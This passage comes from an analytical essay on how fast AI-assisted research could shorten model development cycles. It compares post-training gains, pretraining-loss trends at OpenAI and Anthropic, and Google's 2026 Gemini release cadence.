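| Continued training of an existing model | days to weeks | mostly keeps the old architecture |
| New pretraining run | weeks to months | |

Post-training has produced large gains. The base models of OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, at 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902. 机器之心 reports that the finished models scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that the best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year on its own version of the index. At that rate, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3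 would have taken three to four years, but OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o.

Similarly, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, all had the same loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own test data, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. The objection is therefore wrong if it means that AI researchers can improve only when a new base model arrives.

It is less clear how long a laboratory could continue without new pretraining. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge, post-training as letting it access that knowledge, and the software around it as letting it apply the knowledge. On this view, a laboratory that stopped pretraining would eventually run out of untapped knowledge. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning already gives poor returns, needing about 10,000 times more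 compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. Epoch AI replies that the data are thin and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o3.

Gains from post-training may also be narrower. Epoch AI looked for faster progress on four measures and found no speedup on the measure based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allow only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Automated researchers will often face problems they were not trained on, so this kind of gap would matter for their work.

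In Davidson's version without retraining, the loop improves only through prompts, tools, cheaper inference and perhaps fine-tuning. A real laboratory would use these along with new training runs, so in the middle case the explosion might take between 5 and 16 months. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation of recent acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson counts only from the point when AI does all the research, so meeting Cotra's date would require much shorter runs, very fast acceleration, or large gains without retraining.

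### Four Gemini models in seven weeks

Google released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, an average of about 16 days between releases. This interval measures throughput, not how long the whole cycle takes for one model. A laboratory that starts a three-month run every two weeks can release a model every two weeks, even though each one takes three months.

The models also don't all seem to be separate generations. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Neon, the fourth, scored only one point higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on the firm's index, but it generated nearly twice as many tokens per second and cost about 17 percent less per task. Neon looks more like a cheaper variant of Carbon than a successor that Carbon helped to design. A laboratory can make such a variant by post-training a smaller model alongside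 the larger one.

The releases show that Google can finish, test and launch models in quick succession. If it released four models a year instead, better models might be ready months before they launched. But the important interval for the feedback loop is from when a model starts helping with research to when that research produces a better model.

### Pretraining loss in 2026

OpenAI's data on its base models are more informative, because they leave out post-training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct next token. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to about 47 percent.

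*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken six and a half years.

Base models have improved much faster despite the need for new training runs. But a laboratory can speed up progress by improving more with each new model, without releasing models more often. gw argues that this is mostly what happened. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the base model of March 2026, called Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated improvements, and used chips that were already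 available. These steps don't require shorter runs or much help from AI, and they could not produce another such jump without a new backlog of improvements.

The measurement is uncertain too. Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts this, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The capability index also did not accelerate nearly as much as the loss did.

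gw guesses that five to six months separated Spud from the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. With a run of three to four months, training would fill between half and four-fifths of that gap. In Davidson's figures from early 2025, a three-month run filled only an eighth to a quarter of the one to two years between frontier models. If gw is right and the steps didn't overlap, training has become a much larger part of the cycle. Speeding up everything else could then make new base models arrive at most 1.25 to 2 times as often, unless OpenAI also shortened its runs.

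Judging by Anthropic's internal models, upgrades can come closer together. Their loss was 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November, which fits either separate training runs or continued training of one model. If each model came from its own three-month run, the run for the November model began around August, before the September model existed. The September model could have helped monitor that run or do post-training, but not design the pretraining. If Anthropic kept training one model, each upgrade may have taken only weeks.
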